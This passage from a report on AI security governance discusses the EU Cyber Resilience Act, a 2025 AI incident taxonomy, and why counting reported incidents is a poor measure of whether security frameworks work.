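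Ordinary product law may cover some systems that the AI Act does not. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and connected devices, many of them outside the AI Act's high-risk list. The first European standard to support the Cyber Resilience Act came out on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

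### Whether adopters suffer fewer incidents

All the comparisons above rate texts. None measures whether organisations that follow a framework suffer fewer attacks.

Incident records do not fill this gap. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) classifies 133 incidents reported between May and November 2025. Misuse accounted for 61%, unreliable output for 27% and the supply chain for 5%. The misuse category includes both prompt injection and deepfakes, so its share is a poor measure of how common attacks like EchoLeak are. The counts also do not show which organisations had adopted a framework. Huwyler adds that bias and drift are probably undercounted because companies often do not disclose such failures.

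The closest evidence is the SANS finding that industrial sites under mandatory rules had smaller losses, but it concerns industrial security in general and does not prove that the rules reduced the losses.

A better study would follow similar companies before and after they adopted a standard, and would measure losses as well as incidents. Counting incidents alone could make a good standard look harmful. Suppose an insurer suffers ten attacks a year and detects three. It then adopts a standard that improves its logging, and detects eight. Its reported incidents have more than doubled, although the number of attacks is the same and it can now respond to five more of them.
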